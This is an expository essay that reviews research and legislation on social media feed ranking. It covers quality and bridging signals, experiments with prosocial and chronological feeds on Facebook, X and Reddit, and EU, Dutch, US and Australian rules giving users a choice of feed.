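A company can learn from complaints what people want less of. Facebook tested a model that predicted whether a user would dislike a post, trained partly on clicks on the small X in a post's corner. Adding the prediction to the ranking raised the survey measure for "worth your time" by 3.3% and the one for "leads to useful political discussions" by 4.3%. It also cut the prevalence of what Facebook called viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10%. The survey results are useful because they come from a different source than the clicks. A drop in dislikes alone would have been close to circular evidence, because the model was built to predict dislikes.

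Negative reactions are rare. Facebook gets about one for every 200 positive ones, so a small group can more easily manipulate the total. Some people report or block posts to keep others from seeing them. In response, platforms limit how much these signals count and give some users' reports more weight than others'. Facebook also looked for accounts that drew negative reactions from a diverse range of people, which is harder for one faction to fake. Using this signal moved measures such as "is this high quality" by more than 2%.

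Quality scores can reflect facts that viewers have no way of knowing. In 2019, Facebook found that people outside the United States, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. They mainly copied and reposted material with high engagement. A formula that predicts likes will promote these posts because people like them, but a score based on where a post came from can demote them.

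Two company experiments suggest that using such scores reduces activity at first but increases it over time. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had risen above that of a holdout group. Facebook gave a random group of users a ranking with fewer quality terms. After a month these users were more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

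A launch test of a week or two would probably have led YouTube to drop its change, and it would have given Facebook a reason to remove its quality terms for everyone. This fits the model of impulsive users described earlier, in which tempting posts raise engagement until people start staying away.

However, the Facebook result mostly concerns junk that hardly anyone would defend. After the first month, the terms that made the most difference were those against clickbait and pages built to carry advertisements. We can't infer that a term favoring informative or civil posts would have the same effect. Both results also became public through books about the companies, which don't give enough detail to check them.

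### Bridging

Some proposed signals concern relations between groups of users. Ovadya and Thorburn use "bridging" for anything that increases mutual understanding and trust across a divide. A bridging-based ranking favours posts that people on different sides approve of, or posts with traits thought to ease the divide.

Suppose 90% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans who see one post approve of it, while another post gets 50% approval from each group. If the groups are the same size, both posts have the same total approval, so a formula that counts likes scores them equally. A bridging formula might score each post by the lower of its two figures, which gives the first post 0.10 and the second 0.50. Community Notes, the X feature that lets users attach corrections to misleading posts, similarly displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful.

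Content that both sides approve of seems to be of higher quality. An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments with a politically mixed audience tended to be much better than comments with a uniform one, with more respectful language and less engagement with bullying. This was a correlation, however, and harmless material such as cat pictures also appeals to both parties. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge that a bridging feed might fill up with harmless material that does nothing for political relations.

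They also distinguish bridging from showing people more posts from the other side, which some research has found can make hostility worse. They treat bridging as a matter of degree, since the same recommender system could bridge or polarize depending on how much weight it gives these signals relative to engagement.

### Five rankers on three platforms

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankers on Facebook, X and Reddit during and after the 2024 American presidential election. They recruited people who did at least 30% of their social media use on a computer, and had them install a browser extension that could change their feeds. The trial ran for six months, and the results cover 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week. The researchers randomly assigned 2,729 people to a control group that saw the platforms' usual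 ranking, and the rest to one of the five rankers. Three of the rankers came from a competition. The core team chose the other two, which used software from Jigsaw, a Google unit that helped fund them.

Uprank Bridging reordered posts and comments by the average of six traits: reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. The researchers had planned to include nuance as well, but dropped it because the software was mostly detecting long comments. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic used the same six traits and subtracted two penalties:

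$$\text{score}=\text{bridging}-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{persuasion}-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{toxicity}$$

Here persuasion covers rhetoric such as fearmongering, stereotyping and moral outrage, and toxicity covers language such as insults and threats. Neither ranker added or removed posts. On average, they moved each post by about 30% of the list's length, or 15 places in a list of 50. The formula has no term for engagement, but the platform's own ranking had already picked the posts on the list, so engagement still strongly influenced what people saw.

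The other three rankers brought in new posts. Diverse Approval replaced posts about political and social issues with ones that a language model predicted both an average Republican and an average Democrat would find valuable. The team did not systematically check these predictions, which may differ from what real Republicans and Democrats would say. Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mainly with posts that ran against expectations, such as the news that Texas was producing more solar energy than California. Add News filled up to 15% of the feed with stories from 95 reliable outlets of varied politics, matched to the subjects each person already saw.

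The researchers measured affective polarization, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one, by asking people how warmly they felt towards each side and how comfortable they were with having friends from it. A second index combined four questions about recent experience on the platforms, such as whether people had learned something useful or seen something bad for the world. The table gives changes in both measures in standard deviations, and changes in time spent in minutes per day. Bold marks results statistically significant at the 5% level.

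| Ranker | Polarization | Reported experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.042** | −0.016 | **−0.37** | **+0.48** | **−0.22** |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | **−0.46** | **+0.36** | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | **−0.51** | +0.01 |
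| Add News | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | **−0.38** | +0.19 | −0.04 |

Across all five rankers, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. On a 100-degree scale, the difference in warmth between the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees from an average of 40. Stray and colleagues compare this with the long-term rise in American polarization of about 0.6 degrees a year, which makes the reduction equal to around two and a half years of that rise. It is equally accurate to say that the gap shrank by 4%, which sounds much smaller. The effect is within the normal range for this kind of work. According to Cunningham and colleagues, even large changes to ranking usually move broad attitudes by less than 0.05 standard deviations.

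The evidence for the fall is moderate. The 1.5-degree figure on its own is significant only at the 10% level. The full index is significant at the 5% level, but it was one of ten main outcomes, and testing more outcomes makes it more likely that one will appear significant by chance. The index would not be significant after a strict correction for ten tests. Among people who hadn't used X in the two weeks before the trial, the fall was about half as large and not significant. But all five rankers moved polarization in the same direction, and the researchers had committed in advance to pooling them.

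The polarization result also covers less than six months. The final survey took place in January 2025, three to four months after most of the changes began, and 3,739 people answered it. People in the control group dropped out at about the same rate as everyone else, so dropout probably didn't bias the comparison.

General trust in other people rose slightly, but the researchers found no significant overall effect on well-being, empathy for the other party, support for political violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence, or knowledge of the news. Even Add News did not improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. The trial gives no direct evidence that reducing hostility prevents violence.

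People's reported experience worsened by 0.038 standard deviations overall. This result is statistically stronger than the one for polarization and would remain significant under the strict correction. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes account for most of the decline. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be upsetting, that posts which contradict people's assumptions can be unpleasant, and that these rankers may have displaced posts people valued from accounts they followed. Displacement can't fully explain the decline, because Diverse Approval also replaced posts with ones from outside sources and had no such effect. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* adds that the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team never had a proper cycle of testing the rankers with users.

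The effects on time spent depended on the platform. Overall, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, 0.20 fewer on Reddit and 0.32 more on X. Participants averaged only about five and a half minutes a day on Facebook in the browser, just under two on Reddit and three on X, so use fell by about 7% on Facebook and 11% on Reddit, and rose by about 11% on X. The researchers don't know why X was different.

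These overall figures are almost identical to the results for the two Uprank rankers alone, which started about a month before the others, so they seem to provide little information about the other three. Overall time on X rose, but Diverse Approval cut it by half a minute a day, or about 17%. The paper's subtitle, which describes less polarization "without Sacrificing Engagement", fits X under most of the rankers better than it fits Facebook. Still, the overall rise on X shows that the existing ranking wasn't maximizing the time people spent there, so a company can't assume that a change for the public's benefit will reduce the attention it gets.

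The team expects larger effects if a platform adopted one of these rankers. The trial didn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Less polarized users might also share less polarizing material with their friends, and politicians and journalists might write differently to do well under the new ranking. These larger effects are plausible, but the trial couldn't test for them. Writers might also learn to produce whatever the software scores as compassionate.

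### Turning hostility up and down

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a shorter experiment on X that changed only one kind of post. The experiment ran in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 American users. *Science* published the study in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

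A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party, support for political violence, opposition to bipartisan cooperation and biased treatment of facts. A post with at least four of them counted as hostile, and such posts made up about a tenth of participants' feeds. After three days of ordinary use, the extension changed the feeds for a week. In one experiment, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut the number people saw by 91%. In the other, it added about 11 hostile posts a day to people's feeds, which raised their exposure by 23%. Each experiment had its own control group.

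On a 100-point scale, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party afterwards, while those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, and the true effect of seeing fewer could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. But opposite treatments had opposite effects, which is better evidence than either result alone. About three quarters of participants said the extension had made no difference to their experience, so probably few of them were giving answers they thought the researchers wanted.

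In answers to questions placed in the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger 5 points lower out of 100 and their sadness nearly 4 points lower. People who saw more hostile posts rated both higher by similar amounts. The survey after the experiment found no significant difference in emotions, so these effects probably faded quickly.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time on X, number of sessions, reposts or likes, but the experiment was too small to detect modest differences. The rates of reposting and liking were still lower with fewer hostile posts and higher with more, as one would expect if hostility attracts engagement.

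Stray and colleagues cite the 2.1 degrees as similar to their own 1.5, although the first number measures warmth towards the other party and the second measures the gap in warmth between the two parties. Piccardi and colleagues also accepted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political and asked them to use X every day, which gave the change more chance to work. Even so, two trials have found that changing which posts people see can slightly reduce hostility between parties. Demoting hostile posts worked in both, so it has better support than promoting kind ones. Uprank Bridging, which only promoted posts, had no significant effect on polarization, although the trial was too small to show that the two Uprank rankers differed.

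### Who decides what is prosocial

In both trials, the researchers decided how to change the feeds, as a company would. Participants agreed to the changes, but they didn't choose them and weren't told which version they had. The trials therefore test the signals but not how people would respond to a ranker they had picked. Someone who asks for more news may react quite differently from someone who finds it in the feed without knowing why. An earlier experiment by Ro'ee Levy, which Stray and colleagues use for comparison, asked Facebook users to subscribe to news outlets from the other political side themselves. It reduced polarization by 0.03 standard deviations, compared with 0.044 for Add News, but the treatments differed in too many ways to say whether choosing mattered.

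If a platform adopted one of these rankers for everybody, users wouldn't even have agreed to an experiment. Critics could reasonably call that paternalistic, since a company would be adjusting people's feelings about their political opponents because it thought other feelings would be better. Ovadya and Thorburn say it is an open question whether anyone can influence a population this way while respecting people's agency. They also list political objections. Bitter conflict has sometimes driven social change, and a ranking that calms it may favour people who are content with how things are. Some groups may not deserve bridging, and people on both sides of one divide may share a prejudice against a third group, so that a post attacking that group would count as bridging.

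Labels can contain political judgments. Piccardi and colleagues counted opposition to bipartisan cooperation as one of their eight attitudes, and posts expressing it were among the best predictors of colder feelings by the end of the study. But refusing to compromise with the other party is an ordinary position in a democracy, and sometimes the right one. Requiring four of the eight attitudes protects a post that expresses only this one, but it doesn't settle who should choose the attitudes.

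Stray and colleagues reply that they want to turn destructive conflict into constructive conflict, not to remove conflict or make people agree. They took their measures of success from earlier research on hostility, empathy and violence, and none depends on a person's views about taxes or abortion. Ovadya and Thorburn add that any system for allocating attention influences people, and that companies already make such decisions with much less benevolent aims. Chenyan Jia, who worked on the X experiment, told Northeastern University's news site that her team moved posts without removing any because it was wary of censorship concerns.

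These replies answer the charge of influence well. There is no neutral ranking to go back to, and a formula that promotes quarrels because people comment on them also affects how those people feel about each other. The replies are weaker on the question of who decides. Already influencing users doesn't entitle a company to influence them in a new way, and software that can lower hostility can also raise it, as the X experiment showed within a week.

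Participants in the larger trial were no happier and reported slightly worse experiences, so the case for these rankers has to rest on benefits to other people, as the case for a limit on car exhaust does. "Paternalism" is therefore also not quite the right word, since a paternalist overrides people's choices for their own good. People accept limits that protect others more readily when a public body sets them and the benefit is clear. Here a private company would set them, and the benefit is small so far.

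The objection is stronger against replacing posts than against reordering them, because replacing posts from accounts a person chose to follow overrides that choice, while reordering leaves every post available. Neither of the two rankers that only reordered posts caused a significant drop in reported experience, and the one that also demoted toxic posts had nearly the largest effect on polarization. A company that wanted to try this could start with a ranker of that kind and lose little.

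A platform could also offer the ranker as an option. Members of the Challenge team are working on versions that Bluesky users could choose for themselves, which would largely address the complaint about who decides. But the people most hostile to the other party may be the least likely to choose a feed that reduces their hostility.

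## Turning personalised ranking off: experiments and laws

The simplest control a platform can offer is a switch that turns personalised ranking off. Users make only one decision, and lawmakers can describe the switch in a sentence, which helps explain why several governments have chosen it. Researchers have tested chronological feeds on Facebook, Instagram and X, but they mostly assigned people to a feed rather than letting them choose.

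### What the switch removes

When a user switches to a chronological feed, the company still moderates posts and inserts advertisements, but it retrieves only recent posts by followed accounts and no longer ranks them with the value model. This removes the predictions of clicks and comments, along with the quality scores, the survey predictions and the penalties for posts that the user would probably report. A user who dislikes the quarrels in a ranked feed therefore cannot escape them this way without also losing the clickbait filter.

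This can give frequent posters a large advantage. Suppose a woman follows five news outlets that each post 20 times a day and 95 friends who each post once every two days. The outlets supply 100 of the roughly 148 daily posts, or about two thirds. If posts arrive evenly around the clock and she reads the newest 30 each evening, she sees only posts from the last five hours and misses about four in five of her friends' posts. A ranked feed could move up some of the friends' posts she would miss and hold back an outlet's fifth post of the hour.

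Users of a chronological feed discover less, because they see a stranger's post only if an account they follow reposts it. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models a chronological feed in which users see only prominent accounts they have already retweeted. In the model, engagement fell on average but spread more evenly across those accounts, because the ranked feed had concentrated it on the ones favoured by similar users. Frequent posters can gain from a chronological feed, even as the most popular accounts lose some of their advantage.

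Not every "off" setting produces a chronological feed, and the differences matter for the laws.

| Setting | Whose posts appear | What sets the order |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Followed accounts | Time of posting |
| Followed accounts, ranked | Followed accounts | Predictions about this user |
| Popular | Anyone | Popularity, measured the same way for everyone |

The middle setting removes posts from strangers but leaves the value model in place. The popular setting keeps posts from strangers and stops using the viewer's own history. It still ranks by engagement, but across all users, so a post that provokes many people can do as well as before.

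### Three months on Facebook and Instagram

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest published test of switching to a chronological feed. The researchers worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 American election. From late September to late December, they gave a random half of consenting users a chronological feed and left the rest on the normal ranking. The samples were about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram.

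Participants on the chronological feed spent substantially less time on the platforms than those on the ranked feed, about a fifth less on Facebook and a ninth less on Instagram. Both groups were heavier users than most. On Facebook, the ranked group spent 73% more time each day than the average American user, and the chronological group spent 37% more. On Instagram, the figures were 107% and 84%.

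Turning ranking off also changed which posts people saw, in some ways that critics of ranking would not want. The share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds on Facebook and more than a fifth on Instagram. People saw more political content on both platforms. On Facebook, the share of uncivil posts fell by almost half, and people saw more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

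Facebook's ranking may have been demoting untrustworthy sources, which would explain why their share of the feed rose when it became chronological. The number of posts people saw from these sources would have risen less than the share did, because people scrolled less. If the total number of posts seen fell in proportion to time spent, people would have seen about a third more posts from untrustworthy sources on Facebook.

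The comparison by Guess and colleagues may also make Facebook's ranked feed look better than it usually was. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Facebook had introduced emergency changes around the election to suppress misinformation, so the ranking in the study was not the one people had in quieter times.

After three months, the chronological feed had made no significant difference to affective polarization, polarization on issues, political knowledge or other main attitudes. Because the samples were so large, this is good evidence against a sizeable effect of the switch on individuals within that time. It is weaker evidence about the effects of ranking itself. Milli and colleagues note that the experiment could not capture what happens when ranking changes what people write. Everyone in the chronological group was still reading posts by people who wrote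 for an audience with ranked feeds.

### Twitter's long holdout

Twitter's chronological holdout, which began in 2016, lasted far longer. It included nearly two million daily active accounts, according to *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2022). Huszár and colleagues compared how far politicians' tweets travelled in ranked and chronological feeds, and found that ranking boosted the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries they studied.

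Bandy and Lazovich used the same holdout for *Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter* (2022), with data from November 2021. They studied tweets that were insulting or crude but broke no rules. These tweets made up a slightly smaller share of what people saw in ranked feeds than in chronological ones. But people with ranked feeds looked at more tweets overall, so they saw a larger number of these tweets.

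On this evidence, which feed is less abusive depends on whether we count insults per hundred tweets or per month. The monthly total seems the better measure of a person's overall exposure, and by that measure much of the benefit of a chronological feed comes from using the app less. The rate matters more for judging the quality of the time someone does spend. On Facebook, by contrast, even the share of uncivil posts fell without ranking, so results from one company's ranking don't carry over reliably to another's.

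Long holdouts have an advantage over experiments of a few weeks, because people have time to adjust by following or unfollowing accounts.

### Switching on is not the reverse of switching off

Unlike the other experiments, the one on X by Gauthier and colleagues recruited both people who already used a ranked feed and people who already used a chronological one. In 2023, X users could choose between a ranked "For you" tab and a chronological "Following" tab. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. Some therefore had ranking switched on, some had it switched off, and the rest kept the feed they already used. The main results cover 4,965 American users.

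The table gives the effect of each switch, compared with people who started on the same feed and stayed there, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | **+5.2** | −1.6 |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | **+4.7** | +0.9 |
| Called investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | **+5.5** | −1.0 |
| Held a negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky | **+7.4** | −0.8 |
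| Followed a conservative account | **+3.7** | +0.2 |

The results in bold are statistically significant at the 5% level. Switching ranking on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of all the questions about policies and current events. Neither switching ranking on nor switching it off had a significant effect on affective polarization, party identification or well-being.

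A small sample can't explain the lack of an effect from switching the ranked feed off. About three times as many participants began on the ranked feed as on the chronological one, so the estimates for switching off are more precise than those for switching on. If switching off had reversed the effects of switching on, the experiment would very probably have detected it.

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain part of the asymmetry. X's ranking promoted conservative posts and demoted traditional news outlets. People who saw those posts began following conservative political activists, and they kept following them after leaving the ranked feed. A chronological feed shows posts from accounts the user follows, so a long-time user who turns ranking off still sees posts from accounts they found through it.

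This probably isn't the whole explanation. The rise in people following a conservative account was smaller than the changes in opinion, and the researchers could check the accounts of only about half the participants. The experiment also didn't randomise which feed people started on, and the two starting groups differed in more than their past exposure. Most people who started on the chronological tab had switched away from X's default, and people who do that may be easier to influence with a ranked feed, perhaps because they have seen less of one.

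The asymmetry still matters for interpreting Guess and colleagues, who tested only switching ranking off. Their finding that users' politics didn't change is compatible with ranking having changed them years earlier. But the asymmetry was found on a platform with a different owner, different posts and a different ranking formula, so it doesn't show that this happened on Facebook or Instagram.

The effect of turning ranking off may also depend on how long a person has used the platform. Someone who turns it off after ten years keeps a list of followed accounts that ranking helped to build. If Gauthier and colleagues are right about the mechanism, turning it off would do more for someone who does so on the day they join. A platform could narrow the difference by showing people which of their follows began with a recommendation and offering to remove them.

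*Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) describes a shorter experiment in which participants spent a week on each of X's two timelines. The ranked timeline carried less news, but of better quality. Switching timelines changed what participants saw and did much more than it changed their opinions of the platform and the information it gave them. People who can't perceive much difference between two feeds will have trouble choosing between them, even with a well-designed button for switching.

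### How many people turn ranking off

In the survey before the X experiment, 76% of participants said they were using the ranked feed, which was the default, but a substantial minority, 24%, said they were using the chronological one.

The figure has some weaknesses as a measure of demand. It is self-reported and comes from a paid panel of Americans who used X at least several times a month. X also made the chronological feed unusually easy to reach, since it was one of two named tabs. Fewer people would probably find a setting placed behind a logo or three menus deep. On the other hand, the 76% would include people who tried the chronological tab once, disliked having to return to it and gave up.

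A rate of 24% is also weak evidence of what the other users prefer, because the share who opt out depends on both their preference and the effort required. About a quarter of users could want a chronological feed and all of them have chosen it, or about half could want it and half of those have never touched the setting.

When the researchers moved people who had chosen the chronological feed to the ranked one, the participants' combined engagement score rose by 0.14 standard deviations. A defender of ranking could say they had been missing something good, while a critic could say the ranked feed held their attention despite their stated choice. The researchers found no significant change in well-being, but that doesn't show which interpretation is right.

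### Europe requires an option

Article 38 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each of their recommender systems that does not use profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests. The rule began to apply to the first group of platforms in late August 2023.

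Article 27 covers a wider range of platforms but exempts small firms. The platforms it covers must explain in plain language the main factors in their ranking and any way users can change them. A platform that offers several ranking options must let users switch between them at any time, directly from the part of the app where the ranked posts appear.

Companies implemented Article 38 in different ways. TikTok let Europeans turn off personalisation in its main feed, which then showed videos popular in their area and around the world (the popular setting in the table above). Meta let them view Reels and Stories only from accounts they follow, newest first (the chronological setting), and get search results based only on the words they typed. Article 38 allows both because it restricts the use of personal data but does not specify how posts must be ordered.

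Neither article requires the unprofiled feed to be the default, so companies could start users on personalised ranking. Analysts cited in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (Pearlman, 2026) said that platforms had found ways around the European rule, for instance by making the option hard to find.

Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, took Meta to court, arguing that Facebook and Instagram hid the unprofiled feed and sent users back to the profiled one when they reopened the app. On 2 October 2025, in an urgent ruling a few weeks before a national election, the Amsterdam District Court largely agreed. It ordered Meta to give Dutch users a direct and simple way to choose the unprofiled feed, and to keep their choice when they moved to another part of the app or restarted it. Meta had two weeks to comply, after which it would owe €100,000 a day, up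 to €5 million. Meta said it would appeal, and argued that European regulators, not national courts, should decide such questions.

The judgment was preliminary and covered only one country, but its reasoning is relevant to every setting that turns personalised ranking off. Although Meta had provided the option, the court objected to how much work people had to do to keep using it.

American states have concentrated on children. A California law from 2024 bars platforms from showing users they know to be minors an "addictive feed", broadly one that selects posts using data about the user, unless a parent consents. In September 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block that part of the law, though it did block a rule about hiding like counts. New York passed a similar law in 2024, to take effect only after the state's attorney general issued rules. Under both laws, children get an unranked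 feed by default, and only a parent can change that.

### Australia's "My Feed, My Way"

The Australian government published a draft law on 8 September 2026 that goes further than Europe's rules for adults by requiring platforms to ask them which feed they want. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026), social media platforms will have to notify new and existing users and let them choose whether their default feed shows personalised recommendations or the friends and creators they follow.

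The feed choice is part of a broader "digital duty of care", which makes online services responsible for reducing foreseeable harm. Parliament passed the law on 25 November, by 36 votes to 23 in the Senate and 97 to 43 in the House of Representatives (ABC News, *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk*, 2026). The government needed the Greens' support to get the bill through the Senate. In return, the government gave individuals and groups the right to sue platforms that breach the duty (Stan, *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*, 2026).

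The Greens also obtained higher fines. The maximum was A$109.2 million in the September draft. It is now that amount or 5% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, so the percentage applies to companies with turnover above A$2.184 billion. A court decides the penalty in each case. The duty takes effect after 12 months, in late 2027. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to repeal the law if his party wins the 2028 election.

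The September draft of the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) let the communications minister require named services to provide "user empowerment tools", such as control over the kind of content a service recommends, but it did not spell out a choice of feed. A service that failed to provide a required tool would breach the duty of care itself, and so risk the largest fines. Stan reports that under the law as passed, platforms must offer a feed switch and keep it easy to find. They don't have to show users the switch yet, and GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) notes that the department is still consulting on the rules for how the controls will work.

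GeekRadar points out that the government's description specifies which accounts supply posts to the second feed but not how the platform orders them. If the rules don't specify this either, a company could comply by offering a feed of posts from followed accounts, ranked by predicted engagement. Users would no longer see strangers' posts, but the quarrel from the earlier example would still rank above the friend's news.

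Leaving the details to a minister helps because companies redesign their apps faster than parliaments amend laws, but it also gives one office a good deal of power. Rintoul writes in *Social media laws* that the minister can decide which services must comply, which features count as harmful and which controls companies must provide. Taylor called the law "a blank check for political censorship", and the American ambassador warned that vague harms and heavy penalties would push platforms to remove lawful speech. That worry is somewhat justified for the duty to prevent harm, but much less so for the feed choice, which removes no posts and lets users return to the ranking at any time.

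The choice is meant for people over 16, because Australia has barred younger children from holding social media accounts since December 2025. But the law's separate rules for children may limit that choice for older teenagers. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) observed that the September draft treated recommender systems as outright harmful for under-16s, and expected platforms to find it easiest to remove them for 16- and 17-year-olds too. Those teenagers would then get an unranked feed without choosing it.

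### Opt-in, opt-out and forced choice

A law can require an opt-out, where ranking is the default and people can turn it off. It can instead require an opt-in, where the followed-accounts feed is the default and people can turn ranking on. Or it can require a forced choice, where the platform sets no default and asks everyone to choose.

To see how much depends on this, suppose an app has 1,000 users, of whom 600 keep whatever feed they are given and 400 choose for themselves, splitting evenly. Suppose also that all 1,000 would split evenly if the app forced them to choose.

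| Rule | Users on the followed-accounts feed |
|---|---|
| Opt-out (ranking is the default) | 200 |
| Forced choice | 500 |
| Opt-in (followed accounts are the default) | 800 |

The users' preferences are the same in every row, so the opt-out and opt-in figures mostly reflect the preference of whoever set the default. Only the forced choice shows what the 600 would say, and even then they may answer hastily to get past the prompt.

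Most of the experts who spoke to Pearlman preferred an opt-in, though they expected it to be more divisive and to provoke a fierce backlash from the companies. The Greens had also wanted an opt-in. Their approach would require platforms to get a user's explicit consent before showing algorithmic content, according to Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law*. The minister, Anika Wells, rejected an opt-in default in favour of a pop-up with both options.

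The argument for an opt-in is that companies have trained people for years to accept the default. Rashina Hoda, a professor of software engineering at Monash University, told Pearlman that social media encourages an "inertia" that leaves many people passively consuming endless feeds. With an opt-in, that inertia would keep people on the unranked feed. But an opt-in would also move millions of people who may have been content, including the 600 in the example who never asked for either feed. The experiments don't suggest that the move would benefit them. Guess and colleagues found more untrustworthy content on the chronological feed, and Gauthier and colleagues found no gain in well-being. An opt-in is easier to defend as a matter of consent, on the ground that a company should ask before using someone's past behaviour to choose what they see.

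A forced choice respects the people in the middle better, provided that the platform really makes them choose. Some will close the pop-up without reading it. If they then get the ranked feed, the rule works as an opt-out for them, and a company that wants this result has a reason to make the pop-up easy to dismiss. People will also choose differently between "posts picked for you" and "a limited feed" than between "posts we select using your data" and "posts from people you follow". The Australian rules could set the pop-up's wording and button sizes, or require platforms to publish how many people chose each option and how many closed the pop-up. Publishing these numbers would make a badly designed pop-up easier to spot.

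### Whether the app remembers

A choice of feed that lasts only until the app closes is much less useful than it seems. Someone who opens an app ten times a day would have to switch feeds 3,650 times a year. If they remembered half the time, half their visits would still be on the feed they rejected. The company could still report that it offers the option and that most visits take place on the ranked feed.

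The Amsterdam court treated the failure to keep a user's choice of feed as a legal defect, and the Australian government has promised the same standard. Fortune (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said people would get "genuine and enduring choice", and Wells said platforms would have to respect what users chose. GeekRadar suggests that users test this by choosing the followed-accounts feed on Friday and checking whether it is still on the next day. The rules will also need to cover less obvious resets, such as those after an update, on a new phone or when the user taps a notification that opens a recommended video.

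It also matters that the setting lasts if people are as impulsive as the users in the model by Kleinberg and his co-authors. A lasting setting keeps a decision made in a calm moment in force when the user is feeling impulsive. If the app returns to the ranked feed by itself, the user has to decide again when it is hardest, with the most tempting posts already in view.

Companies can fairly object that people change their minds, and that a setting someone chose in 2027 should not bind them in 2030. A button that is always within reach, as Article 27 already requires, or an occasional reminder would solve this. Reminders need to go to users of both feeds. If a platform regularly asks only the people who left the ranked feed whether they want to return, it is pressuring them to give up their choice, even though it saved the setting.

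## Topic settings and plain-language instructions

Users can try to steer a ranked feed, rather than accept it as it is or turn it off, by telling the company what they want to see more or less of. The company still runs the ranking. For years, users could do this mainly by muting words or pressing buttons on individual posts. Newer tools show users the topics the software associates with them, or let them make requests in ordinary sentences.

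The idea of giving users control over their feeds predates topic settings and plain-language instructions. In *Updated Controls for News Feed* (Frantz, 2015), a Facebook product manager told users that "you're the only one who truly knows what is most meaningful to you" and promised them more ways to control what they saw.

### What a click on "not interested" does

When a user mutes a word, the software hides posts that contain it. The user knows exactly what the rule is, but the filter misses synonyms, misspellings and pictures. TikTok extended its filter in 2025 to cover related words, so that someone who filters out "remodeling" also sees less about "renovation", according to Ammon News' *Social media’s next evolution* (2026), a reprint of a TechCrunch article.

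A "not interested" button requires the company to guess what the user meant. Meta (2022) explained this problem when it introduced "Show more" and "Show less" buttons on Facebook, since renamed "Interested" and "Not interested". Pressing "Show more" raises the score of that post and similar ones, and "Show less" lowers it. But someone who presses "Show less" on a cousin's post about a new convertible may want fewer posts from the cousin or fewer posts about cars.

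These clicks are also rare. Someone who likes or comments on posts every day might press one of the buttons once a month. Meta therefore first trained its model on plentiful data, such as likes, and then adjusted it using the button clicks.

Meta also had to change what the model predicted. Platforms usually train models to treat a lack of response as a no. Suppose that 10,000 views of a kind of post produce six clicks on "Show more" and four on "Show less". A model trained in the usual way would predict a 0.06% chance of "Show more", which is too small to affect the ranking much. Meta's model ignores views without a click on either button and predicts which one a person would press if they pressed one, which gives a 60% chance of "Show more".

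The model makes this prediction for everyone, including people who have never pressed either button. A click therefore changes one person's feed and also provides training data for other people's. A button that few people press can still improve many feeds, though the person who presses it may notice little change. Facebook described the effect on the score as temporary, according to Thurrott's *Facebook Gives Users More Control Over Their Newsfeed*.

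### Mozilla's test of YouTube's buttons

In 2022 the Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, tested whether YouTube's buttons did what users wanted. For *Does This Button Work?*, Becca Ricks and Jesse McCrosky used data from 22,722 volunteers who had installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting videos. The volunteers were randomly assigned to groups. When a volunteer pressed the button, the extension sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, depending on the group, or nothing if the volunteer was in a control group.

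The researchers then measured how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones, using a model trained on people's judgments of which videos were alike.

| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

For every 100 such videos that YouTube would recommend to someone who gave no feedback, pressing "not interested" would still leave 89, and even the best control would leave 57.

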